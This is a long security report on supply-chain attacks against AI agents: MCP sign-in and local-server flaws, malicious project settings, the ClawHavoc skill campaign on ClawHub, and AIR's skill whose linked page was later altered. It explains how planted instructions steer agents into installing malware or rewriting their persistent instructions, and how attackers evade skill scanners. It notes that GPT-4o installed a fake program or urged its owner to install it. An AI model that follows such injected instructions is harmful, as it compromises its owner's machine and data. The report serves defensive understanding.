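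The silently patched OpenCode flaw that Poireault (2026) reported in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* is the same as the sign-in flaw that The Hacker News described two days later. Both articles rely on Pillar Security's 19 October post and give the same vulnerable versions and fix. OpenCode also confirmed a breach of its Console that month, in which attackers reached keys that users had stored in a hosted service. Eilon Cohen, Pillar's head of security research, told Poireault that the breach was unrelated to the flaw.

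Pillar reported the flaw on 29 August, and Anomaly silently fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33. According to The Hacker News, the code change was labelled a refactor (a reorganisation that should not alter what the code does), and neither the change nor the release notes mentioned security. Anomaly also declined to request a CVE, so automated scanners do not warn people who still run an old version. Its security policy places MCP servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary".

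That policy makes sense for a local server, which can already run any code. It makes much less sense for a remote server, which the developer has allowed to offer tools but not to run commands on the laptop. A server that was trustworthy when the developer added it can also get a new owner later. Anomaly evidently thought the behaviour worth fixing, and a CVE would have alerted people to install the fix.

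OpenCode's new version also checks that a login address uses HTTP or HTTPS. This would have blocked the invented scheme in JFrog's most powerful attack, but not Pillar's attack, which used an ordinary HTTPS address. Updating the "open" package fixed the vulnerability. Pillar recommends starting the browser directly and passing it the address as data, so that no shell interprets it.

The flaw is likely to recur because a desktop program that uses OAuth has to open a browser at an address it got from elsewhere. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* identifies this step as a common way for a server to take over the client's computer. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) demonstrated such attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

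A server can misuse the sign-in without running any code. In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP SDK for Python disclosed that a malicious server could direct an application to a login service chosen by the attacker. The application then sent the attacker the credentials it used for the real service. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) notes that the user might see only the genuine login page. Two of the SDK's login methods work without a user, and the fixed version doesn't protect them until the programmer also specifies which login service the credentials belong to.

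### OpenCode's local server

OpenCode has also had flaws like ClawJacked, which let a website send commands to a harness on the visitor's machine. Endor Labs described a local OpenCode server that required no login. A script on a malicious website could open a session and run shell commands. The attack worked in Firefox, while Chrome 142 and later might ask the visitor for permission first.

*Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes another route, through the server's upgrade feature. A web page could submit a hidden form asking OpenCode to upgrade itself to a given version. OpenCode copied the version into a command for npm or a similar installer, which also accepts a web address in that position, so an attacker could supply the address of their own package. The installer then downloaded the package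 and ran its script. The browser's same-origin policy would have kept the page from reading OpenCode's reply, but the attack didn't depend on reading it.

### Settings that arrive with a project

Developers constantly download other people's projects, and coding agents read settings from the project's folder. This helps teams share the same tools and rules, but it also lets anyone who can change the project's files change how the agent behaves on a colleague's computer. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point found three ways to attack Claude Code users through such files.

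The first used hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as to tidy up a file after each edit. Donenfeld and Vanunu put a hook in a project's settings that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code asked its usual question about trusting the folder, they clicked "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened with no further warning. An attacker could have put any command in the hook.

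Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which also covered MCP servers defined in the project. The researchers then found two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance. Because the project could include those settings, it could start its own servers without the user's consent. When the researchers started Claude Code, the calculator opened on top of the trust question before they could answer it. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536.

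The third attack (CVE-2026-21852) exposed the user's Anthropic API key without starting a program. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model, and Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust question. An attacker could use the key to run up charges and to access the workspace's stored files, which are shared by all its keys. Anthropic's service did not let users download files they had uploaded, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which could be downloaded.

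Anthropic fixed the three flaws between August and December 2025, before Check Point published the details. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it starts a project's MCP servers or contacts any model server.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136. It asked for approval before first starting a project's MCP server, but not when the server's command later changed. A colleague could add a harmless server, wait until others had approved it, and then replace its command. As in the OpenShell race, the approval applied to a name, and the program ran whatever that name later referred to. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3 by asking again after any change.

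These were researchers' demonstrations, but Google has also found files of this kind from real attackers. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files that affect coding agents into four groups: those that execute commands, those that instruct the agent, those that connect it to tools and services, and those that extend the editor.

Their clearest example was a folder called "coding-challenge". It contained a task file that an editor reads when someone opens the folder, and the task downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. A user submitted it to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, on 19 March 2026, and no antivirus engine flagged it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed that it was malicious. The downloaded code resembled code used in campaigns often attributed to North Korea, in which attackers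 send technical tests to IT workers.

The article also describes two Claude Code settings files that redirect the agent's requests to unknown third parties, as in Check Point's third attack. The evidence of malice is weaker here, because at least one of the services sells access for cryptocurrency, and some people may have installed its settings deliberately to use Claude more cheaply. They would still be sending their prompts and source code to a company that Google could not identify. The article promotes Google's own scanner and gives no figure for how common such files are.

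### What a trust prompt tells the user

A trust prompt warns the user that a project or add-on may be able to run something, but it usually can't show whether that is safe. A legitimate MCP server and a malicious one can have nearly identical configuration entries, since each may be just a command to download and start a package. The user would have to examine the package to tell them apart.

Approval prompts have also left out information that the programs had. Claude Code's original dialog mentioned that it might execute files "with your permission", which Donenfeld and Vanunu took to mean that another prompt would follow. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a similar omission in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. A website can offer a button that adds an MCP server to the editor, and VS Code shows the proposed settings before the user clicks "Install". The preview showed five fields, but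 VS Code also saved five others. An attacker could therefore show a familiar package name and command and put the harmful part in a hidden field.

A developer's decision to trust a folder can also remain in force after the files in it change. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a hypothetical developer who switches to a stranger's proposed change to review it, then opens Claude Code. Commands in the new files run before the developer types anything. Anthropic holds that trusting a folder also covers versions of the project that the user switches to later. This saves developers from many identical prompts a day, but they need the prompt most when reviewing a stranger's change.

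In some cases the agent itself edits the settings. OX Security attacked Windsurf, also an editor with a built-in agent, by having a developer copy a harmless-looking prompt from a website. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received different text with a hidden instruction to add an MCP server. OX Security reports that Windsurf changed its settings file and started the new server at once, without first showing the change or asking for approval (CVE-2026-30615). OX calls this "zero-click", although the developer visited the site and used the prompt.

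### Whether MCP is unsafe by design

OX Security, which sells tools for securing software development, blames MCP itself for the Windsurf attack and many others. It says the way the official SDKs start local programs is a "critical, systemic vulnerability" that developers inherit when they build on those SDKs. It reports more than 30 disclosures and says it ran commands on six production platforms.

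OX's best evidence comes from those platforms. Letta AI is a service for building agents. Its web page let users add only remote MCP servers, but the server behind the page also accepted local ones, so OX altered a request in transit and ran a command on Letta's own machines. It did much the same on Langflow without logging in. In both cases, someone with no right to run programs on the server could fill in the setting that starts them.

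OX Security's headline figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are less informative. Downloads count every automatic reinstallation and include programs that never let an outsider change the setting. OX could see just over 7,000 servers on the public internet. Its list of ten CVEs gives two different products the same CVE number and marks only three entries as patched.

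OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, for example by adding a list of permitted commands and a flag that programmers would have to set before running an arbitrary command. Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX and promotes its author's agent gateway, quotes Anthropic's reply that the SDKs' current behavior is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and "a secure default". Anthropic later added a note to its security documentation advising caution with stdio.

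According to Model Context Protocol's security policy, the SDK can't protect the user from a malicious local server because the server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy also states that stdio is not a sandbox. The makers of other tools gave OX similar answers. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that they mainly argued for flexibility, saying that a universal standard should not dictate which programs developers may start. ARMO, a security vendor, adds that editors, package managers and the version-control program Git have run commands from project files for years. The North Korean-style task file supports this point, because it needed neither MCP nor an AI model.

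Anthropic's argument that this is not a vulnerability in MCP is the stronger one. The function is meant to start programs, and checking that a program is an MCP server would not help, because an attacker can easily write a malicious MCP server. The failures OX found were in products that let strangers, or a model that had read a stranger's text, control which program the function started.

OX's own results are also evidence against relying on a simple list of permitted commands. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had one, and OX bypassed it in a single step using npx, an approved program that can run other commands. Developers also commonly use npx to start legitimate MCP servers, so a useful list could hardly leave it out. A fixed list of complete commands would be much harder to bypass if web users could only choose from it.

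The request for a flag is more sensible than Anthropic's refusal suggests. The flag would not stop an attack, but a programmer who had to write "allow unsafe command execution" might consider where the command comes from. According to Cantina, MCP's own guidance already treats local server setup as a risk that calls for explicit consent and a sandbox. The SDK does not enforce either.

### Flaws in the servers themselves

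Even an MCP server written without malicious intent can be dangerous if it does not check what the model sends it. In October 2026, researchers from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Montpellier and Dartmouth College published a test of 273 open-source servers, which together offered 3,405 tools. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports that the researchers verified 253 vulnerabilities in 118 of the servers (43%), affecting 343 tools, about a tenth of the total.

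The ToFu system uses fuzzing, in which a program sends another program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for misbehaviour. Ordinary fuzzing looks mostly for crashes, so it can miss a tool that hands over a private file without crashing. ToFu therefore starts from each tool's description. If a tool is supposed to read files only in one folder, ToFu sends it paths that lead outside the folder and monitors which files it opens. A language model reads the descriptions, picks suitable checks from a set of 74 and suggests the first inputs. Ordinary code, rather than the model, decides what counts as a vulnerability by observing what the tool did or whether it rejected the input.

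This makes the count more reliable than one from a scan that only looks for suspicious code. But it still counts cases where individual tools don't behave as described, and the study did not show that an attacker could exploit each one in a real installation. A tool that can read any file is a serious problem on a shared company server, but may add little risk on a laptop where the agent can already read everything.

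An attacker also needs a way to choose the tool's inputs. The researchers demonstrated one they call "Repeat-After-Me". They gave the model text containing a tool request and asked it to repeat the text. When it did, the software around the model treated the repetition as a real request and ran the tool. The attack worked in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. A server's developers therefore can't assume that a well-formed request reflects what the user wanted.

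MCP servers from very different organisations have had the same flaw, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to an address the attacker chooses. The server may be inside a company's network, where it can reach systems that outsiders cannot. Many MCP servers fetch pages or data for an agent, so anyone who can influence the agent, for example through prompt injection, may be able to choose the address.

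Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found this flaw in servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it. Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity score of 8.0 and affected a server that connects agents to databases. Google's fix lets operators specify which network addresses the server may contact, and guards against harmless-looking names that lead to internal addresses.

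Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake. The five cases show that it recurs, but not how often, because they were found by someone looking for them. Google confirmed its case in a public advisory, but Mohiuddin is the only source for several details of the others and for the statement that five US federal MCP servers still had open findings in October.

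JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. According to Mohiuddin, one checked each address against a list of permitted sites, and the other fetched any address it received. The bank's programmers had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw was not in the code they copied.

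## ClawHavoc: malware in the ClawHub skill registry

ClawHavoc, named by the security company Koi, was a deliberate malware campaign, whereas the MCP flaws that Mohiuddin reported were programmers' mistakes. In the last week of January 2026, attackers began uploading skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, to infect the computers of people who installed them. Almost anyone could publish a skill, and OpenClaw's users were used to following setup instructions, so the attackers did not need a software flaw, a stolen token or an exposed gateway.

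### An open registry

ClawHub opened that month. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that it had under 2,000 skills in January and nearly 50,000 by April. According to The Hacker News (2026), the only restriction on publishers was that they needed a GitHub account at least a week old. The Verge Today's *Openclaw ai skill clawhub extensions security nightmare* describes this rule as new in February, so it may not have been in place when the attack began. The rule would not have been much of an obstacle, since an attacker can register accounts in advance.

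Nobody seems to have checked the skills uploaded to ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no sign that any security tool scanned them. Many of the malicious commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and the researchers found their first one within minutes. OpenClaw's developers said they could not review so many submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

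Once installed, a skill runs with the agent's access. OpenClaw later acknowledged that a malicious skill could send out private data, run commands, write messages in the owner's name and download further malware. The optional sandbox would have limited some of this.

### From 341 malicious skills to 1,184

Koi (2026), which sells tools for vetting add-ons, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched with the help of an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. Koi published the report in the agent's voice. Yomtov attributed 335 of the skills to ClawHavoc. Three of the other six used a different fake program but downloaded their Mac malware from the same server, so the campaign may have been slightly larger.

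Most of the malicious skills came from one account, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that many people were attacking ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware, which discovered the campaign independently, counted 386 skills, 354 of them from a publisher called hightower6eu. This publisher repeatedly uploaded the same few skills with random letters added to the names, including 28 copies of one "auto-updater". Copies take up more of the search results, and if the registry removes one, the others remain.

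Koi sorted the ClawHavoc skills by what they pretended to be:

| Disguise | Skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and wallet trackers | 111 |
| YouTube summarisers and downloaders | 57 |
| Share prices and social media trends | 51 |
| Trading bots for Polymarket, a betting site | 34 |
| ClawHub's own command-line program, often misspelled | 29 |
| Automatic updaters | 28 |
| Gmail, Google Calendar and similar | 17 |
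| Trackers for Ethereum transaction fees | 15 |
| Finders of "lost" bitcoin | 3 |

These counts add up to 345, so some categories probably overlap. Cryptocurrency is the most common theme because a thief who copies a wallet's keys can empty it at once, and nobody can reverse the transfer.

*ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, gives a much higher count of 1,184 malicious packages. Koi had examined the skills available at the time of its audit, while Antiy went through ClawHub's full upload history up to 5 February, including packages the registry had since removed. The malicious packages Antiy found came from 12 accounts. The account hightower6eu uploaded 677 of them, and sakaen736jih, which does not appear in OpenSourceMalware's list, uploaded 390.

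Antiy may also have counted each version of a skill separately. For example, it attributes two packages to the account behind a fake weather skill called rankaj, while Koi lists only one skill of that name. The larger list also doesn't contain all of the smaller one, because Antiy attributes 10 packages to a publisher called jordanprater, while OpenSourceMalware attributes 16 to the same publisher.

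The 1,184 figure is therefore a total of uploads over time, and dividing it by the number of skills on ClawHub on a given day gives a meaningless percentage. When Antiy published its report, the registry held 3,498 skills, and most of the 1,184 were no longer among them. Koi's count had risen to 824 by 16 February, out of more than 10,700 skills, or about 8%.

### How one infection worked

Suppose someone wants OpenClaw to follow share prices and finds a skill called "Yahoo Finance". VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) takes apart a skill of that name from hightower6eu. Together with Koi's and Antiy's analyses, it shows how the attack worked:

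1. The skill's SKILL.md looks like ordinary documentation. Some of these files ran to 500 or 700 lines, and Antiy suspects that the attackers had an AI model write them. A section headed "Prerequisites" states that the skill will not work without a helper program.
2. For Windows, the text links to a ZIP file on GitHub and gives the password to open it. The password is there because antivirus scanners can't look inside a locked file. The program in the ZIP can record what the user types.
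3. For a Mac, the text sends the user to a text-sharing site to copy a command into the Terminal. The readable part of the command only displays an official-looking address. The working part is in Base64, an encoding that a computer can easily reverse but a person can't read at a glance.
4. The decoded command fetches a script from the attackers' server. The script downloads a program, removes the label that macOS puts on files from the internet so that it can check them, and starts the program.
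5. The program, an infostealer called Atomic Stealer, displays a fake box asking for the Mac's password. It then gathers the victim's data into a ZIP file and uploads it.

Atomic Stealer is much older than OpenClaw. According to Koi, criminals rent it through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords from the Mac's keychain, logins and cookies from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents and SSH keys. OpenSourceMalware thought the program was a new strain of NovaStealer, a different infostealer, but Koi, VirusTotal and Antiy all identified it as Atomic Stealer, and Antiy had decrypted its settings.

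The security company Trend Micro analysed two samples and found that the malware could also replace the programs people use with hardware wallets, which are small devices that keep cryptocurrency keys offline. Neither sample took .env files, where many OpenClaw users keep the keys to their AI services. Trend Micro could not explain this. Perhaps the attackers had rented a general-purpose infostealer and not adapted it to agents.

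These fake setup instructions are a form of ClickFix, a trick that spread worldwide from 2024. Usually, a web page reports an invented fault and offers a command to "fix" it. Victims run the command themselves, so the attacker does not have to break through any protection. The trick is more convincing in a skill because software often has prerequisites and the user has just chosen to install something.

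Antiy argues that technical people are especially at risk. They are more likely to be able to follow the instructions than someone who has never opened a terminal, and they may be less wary of developers' tools than of email attachments. This is plausible, but Antiy has no figures on who was deceived.

No antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill file, because it contained almost no code. Its instructions led users to a malicious Mac program, and VirusTotal describes this workflow as the malware. Sixteen engines flagged the Mac program, so good antivirus software might still have protected a user at the last step.

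### When the agent follows the instructions

The agent reads SKILL.md too, and it can run commands. In Trend Micro's tests, OpenClaw visited the website named in a skill and read the setup instructions there. Whether it followed them depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o either installed the fake program silently or kept prompting the user to install it.

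Trend Micro gives no success rates, and newer models have since overtaken both of those tested, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an agent would behave now. The second GPT-4o result is still interesting because the agent passed the attackers' request on to its owner. A person who would ignore a stranger's instruction to install a "driver" might well accept it from their own assistant.

Even with a compliant agent, the attack on a Mac still required the owner to type the password into the fake box. The program also requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might already have granted this permission.

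### Instructions that outlast the skill

A few skills on ClawHub worked quite differently. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), published on 5 February, describes five:

| Skill | What it appeared to be | What it also did |
|---|---|---|
| better-polymarket | A search tool for betting odds | Opened a live command line for the attacker |
| wake-up | A "collective consciousness" for agents | Told the agent to recruit other agents |
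| evilweather | A weather report | Added the attacker's key to those allowed to log in to the machine |
| rankaj | A weather report | Sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address |
| devinism | An "AI religion" | Wrote lines into the agent's permanent instructions |

The first of these contained more than 460 lines of working code for looking up odds. The attacker had hidden one harmful command in the search function. Koi concluded that the command ran whenever the agent searched, but VirusTotal found that a function called "warmup" also ran it as soon as the script started, so even asking the script for its help text would trigger the attack. The victim's computer then connected to the attacker, because firewalls are less likely to block outgoing connections than incoming ones.

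The wake-up skill instructed the agent to promote the skill to others and to check a website every four hours for new instructions. It also kept count of "infections". VirusTotal thought it was probably an art project or a social experiment. Evilweather also looks like a test. It fetched a real weather report for London before adding the key, and the key was useful only if the machine accepted logins from outside.

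The installer for Devinism, the most novel skill, added "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which the agent reads in every session. Deleting the skill's folder does not remove those lines, so the agent keeps reading them as if its owner had written them. Antivirus software has nothing to find, because no malicious program is running and the change is just a few ordinary sentences.

The person behind devinism called it a "benign memetic virus" and was open about what it did. VirusTotal shows that the method works but names no attacker who has used it to do harm. An attacker could easily adapt it, though, by adding a single line that tells the agent to run commands without asking or to prefer a website the attacker controls. Tan and colleagues' experiment with backdoors in the agent's working folder suggests that models are poor at noticing such additions. VirusTotal recommends guarding these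 files like SSH keys, by making them read-only and checking every change.

Some of the early "auto-updater" skills used an older way of surviving removal. According to Unit 42, they also set up a scheduled task on the computer that kept contacting the attackers' server after the owner had deleted the skill.

Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* reports that another group posted comments under popular, legitimate skills instead of publishing its own. The comments offered a command that would supposedly solve a problem. The command downloaded malware from the server that ClawHavoc had used, and checking the skill would not have protected users because the command was in the comments.

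### How ClawHub responded

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, the mass upload began on 31 January, and Koi published its findings on 1 February. By 3 February, according to Antiy, the project had announced that it had removed the skills by hand. Two days after the announced clean-up, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from one publisher. OpenSourceMalware, which had contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times before getting an answer, found that most of the skills were still in ClawHub's public GitHub repository. Trend Micro later found them there too, along with copies on other skill sites.

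Steinberger also added a button for reporting skills. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once three different users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. This works well for a single bad skill but not for many copies. Unless a moderator banned the account, hiding hightower6eu's 354 skills would have taken 1,062 reports from at least 54 people.

Next, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill. ClawHub packs a skill's files into a ZIP and computes its hash. If VirusTotal has not analysed that exact file before, ClawHub uploads it, and a Gemini model reads the whole skill and summarises what it would do. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub repeats the scan daily.

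OpenClaw's announcement acknowledged that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary English does not match any known virus. Attackers also used a simpler way to avoid detection, keeping the malicious command out of the skill's files. OpenSourceMalware later found 40 skills that named only an outside website for their "prerequisite" and put the command there. The skill in Trend Micro's test used this method, and VirusTotal had rated it benign.

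Koi offered its own checker, Clawdex, a skill that people can install from ClawHub. By mid-February, Koi was also finding fake security scanners among the malicious skills, so owners had to be careful when choosing a scanner too.

ClawHub's current rules ban practices like those used in ClawHavoc. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits disguised install commands, installers that run downloaded code nobody can easily review, and large numbers of near-identical skills. It also bars publishers from inflating their download counts or switching accounts to escape a ban. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who scores badly enough gets an automatic warning and may lose the account if the next check after the warning's deadline gives the same result. These checks would probably catch another publisher like hightower6eu,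 but a publisher with one or two skills would not stand out.

### The same trick in May

On 17 May, one account published two skills for users of TradingView, a site for following financial markets. Both included instructions for Mac users to install a prerequisite from a text-sharing site, where an encoded command downloaded an infostealer. In its June report, Unit 42 calls the method "structurally identical" to ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the skills and given no verdict on the other.

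Unit 42 found three more harmful skills that were still available in May. One delivered Atomic Stealer from the original ClawHavoc server, more than three months after Koi had exposed it. The skill's author had padded a file to 22 MB because many scanners skip very large files. The other two skills contained no conventional malware.

The first of these, money-radar, gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. The skill required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering a question, and always to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. Websites also earn commissions from links, but users have less reason to suspect this when the advice comes from their own agent.

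The second, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new coin. The publisher could buy the coin first at the lowest price, use the agents' activity to fake demand and sell to outsiders as the price rose. Unit 42 calls this a "pump-and-dump" scheme carried out through agents.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen new ones.

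### Official names in other people's hands

In June 2026, researchers found a weakness in how ClawHub identified publishers. Besides skills, the registry offers plugins for OpenClaw's gateway. A plugin's name can begin with a scope, a prefix such as "@openclaw/" that is supposed to identify the publisher. On npm, only members of an organisation can publish under its scope.

Manifold Security looked at all 1,508 plugins on ClawHub and found 557 with a scope, which is a name prefix such as "@openclaw/". *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 23 of these used "@openclaw/" or "@clawhub/" but belonged to unrelated accounts, including one named "@openclaw/security-gate". This practice, called scope squatting, would have reassured a careful user who checked the prefix, whereas ClawHavoc's misspelled names worked only on people who did not look closely.

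OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* requires a package's scope to match the publisher's account. But Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that ClawHub had not reserved official scopes for their owners among packages already on the site.

Manifold reviewed the code of all 23 plugins and found nothing malicious, so this was a weakness that attackers could have used rather than an attack. Some of the plugins could, for example, make payments or export the agent's configuration. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted the plugins and set up a way to dispute a name, according to HEAL Security.

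### Downloads and victims

Nobody has published a count of ClawHavoc's victims, and the closest available figures are download counts. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu, or about 20 per skill. The 60 packages that Antiy could still reach on 5 February had 14,285 downloads in total, or about 240 each.

Download counts could overstate the number of victims many times over. Researchers and automated scanners also download skills, and Koi alone examined every skill on the registry. Publishers can also inflate the counts, which is why ClawHub now forbids it. After a ClawHavoc skill was downloaded, the infostealer was installed only if the user or the agent followed the setup instructions and antivirus software missed the program. On a Mac, the owner also had to enter a password.

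Antiy's report states that the skills infected Windows and Mac users, but only in an AI-generated timeline that gives no number or example. There may have been victims even though no cases are known, because someone who finds their wallet empty weeks later may never connect the theft with a skill for summarising YouTube videos.

People readily installed unfamiliar skills. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who became OpenClaw's lead security adviser, published a harmless skill as a test, and 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours, according to Paubox. The attackers also kept the original server running for more than three months, and somebody reused the fake prerequisite in May, which suggests that the method worked. But this is weak evidence about OpenClaw's users in particular, because the operators of a rented infostealer may also use the same server against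 other people.

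## How many skills are malicious, and what scanners miss

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub introduced scans that covered only a skill's own files, so attackers moved their commands to outside websites. In June 2026, researchers at the security company AIR took this method further by publishing a skill with no harmful lines, waiting until people had installed it, and then changing a web page whose instructions the skill told agents to follow.

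### A skill made of good advice

The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a real design tool from Google. Before the interview, the agent had to get Stitch's software development kit working. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) finds that a conscientious programmer could have written every one of the setup instructions.

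| Instruction to the agent | Why a careful author might write it | What it gave AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the kit's online documentation as the "ground truth" | The kit is new, so the model's own knowledge may be out of date | The agent believes whatever the page says |
| Install the kit if it is missing | The skill does not work without it | The agent already has permission to install software |
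| Don't bother the user with technical details | The user wants a web page and may not be a programmer | The user is less likely to see what the agent installs |
| Never display the access key | Keys that appear on screen or in logs can leak | The agent shows less of what it is doing |

The only thing wrong with the skill was its documentation link. Google hosts Stitch on its own domain, but the link led to a site owned by AIR with the product's name in its address. Hoppe points out that a person would have to know the real address to notice, and that the agent was no more likely to catch it.

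At first the link led to the genuine documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR later replaced it with a version that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have used any access the agent had. OpenShell's race condition was the same kind of weakness. The program checked a name and the attacker then changed what the name pointed to, though the attacker had to act within moments, while AIR could take weeks.

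AIR also relied on another project's reputation. It opened a pull request (a proposal to add files to someone else's project) to a collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared with the collection's star count. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to question an installation step.

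The skill passed the scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a public verdict dated 23 April, rates the skill "SAFE". It lists the outside download, which is the decisive line, but wrongly describes AIR's site as "the vendor's domain" and the installation as a standard procedure. Checking who owned the domain might have exposed this skill, but not one that linked to a genuine site that an attacker later took over.

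The title of Constantin (2026), *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, claims more than the evidence supports, because AIR tested only some of the scanners on the market. But Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), published three weeks before AIR's report, describes similar results with four malicious skills. Its researchers devised and built three of them in under an hour by reading the scanners' source code and using standard tricks. The fourth took a few hours because its prompt injection needed trial and error. The Hacker News reports that the skills got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. An attacker who can run the same scanner locally can keep changing a skill until it passes before uploading it.

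### Whether AIR reached 26,000 agents

AIR said the skill had reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of all of them. Hoppe, who writes for a company that teaches AI-assisted programming, checked AIR's account against the GitHub records. The pull request, its review and the skill's text are public, so anyone can check how AIR worded the skill and got it accepted. AIR is the only source for the claim that the preparation took less than an hour.

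GitHub's records can't show how many agents fetched the altered page. The Hacker News treats the 26,000 figure, the corporate accounts and the claim of full control as unconfirmed statements by a company with a commercial interest. AIR was launching a marketplace of vetted skills and promoted it at the end of its report.

Public install counters allow a partial check of the 26,000 figure. Claude Marketplaces' *brand-landingpage* showed 20,200 installs in mid-May, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 27,500 in early July, and VibeIndex's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 30,624 at the end of July. If the three sites count in the same way, a straight line between the first two readings gives about 25,400 installs on 22 June, when AIR published its report, so 26,000 is believable as a number of installs.

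AIR's figure is less believable as a count of agents that ran the script. The Hacker News reports that AIR counted agents by the email addresses the script sent back. For that count to match the number of installs, almost everyone who installed the skill would have had to use it after AIR changed the page, and their agents would have had to run the script. People often install things they never use, so AIR may have been counting installs instead, or the match may be a coincidence.

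The counter kept rising after AIR revealed the experiment, and the skill was still in the collection in September. In late July, Tessl, a site that rates skills, gave it 19 out of 20 in one category and passed it on all 16 checks of its structure. The skill probably deserved these marks, which were for clear writing and correct formatting, but a user who took them as a sign of safety would have been misled.

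Many skills depend on pages that someone else controls. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installs in total, that drew instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of those sources may be harmless, but their owners can change them at any time.

A page that a skill links to can also become malicious without the skill's author intending it. Programmers often put a made-up web address in an example as a placeholder for whatever address the reader will use. Manifold Security found that some of these placeholders were real domains that had started redirecting visitors to scams. They appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*). The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors received them, and the researchers saw them on Macs.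 A scanner that opened such a link on another kind of machine might have found nothing wrong.

### Harmless on 5 July, malicious on 11 July

A real attacker used a similar delay that summer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* follows a GitHub account called karli-paperclip, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use:

1. On 2 July, Karli copied the whole Paperclip project, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with almost the same name.
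2. By 5 July, skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs.
3. On 6 July, Karli added malicious code to the copied program but left the skills alone.
4. On 11 July, Karli added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The skills were among the ten most popular on skills.sh that day.
5. On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed everything Zenity had reported, within 12 hours of hearing from the company.

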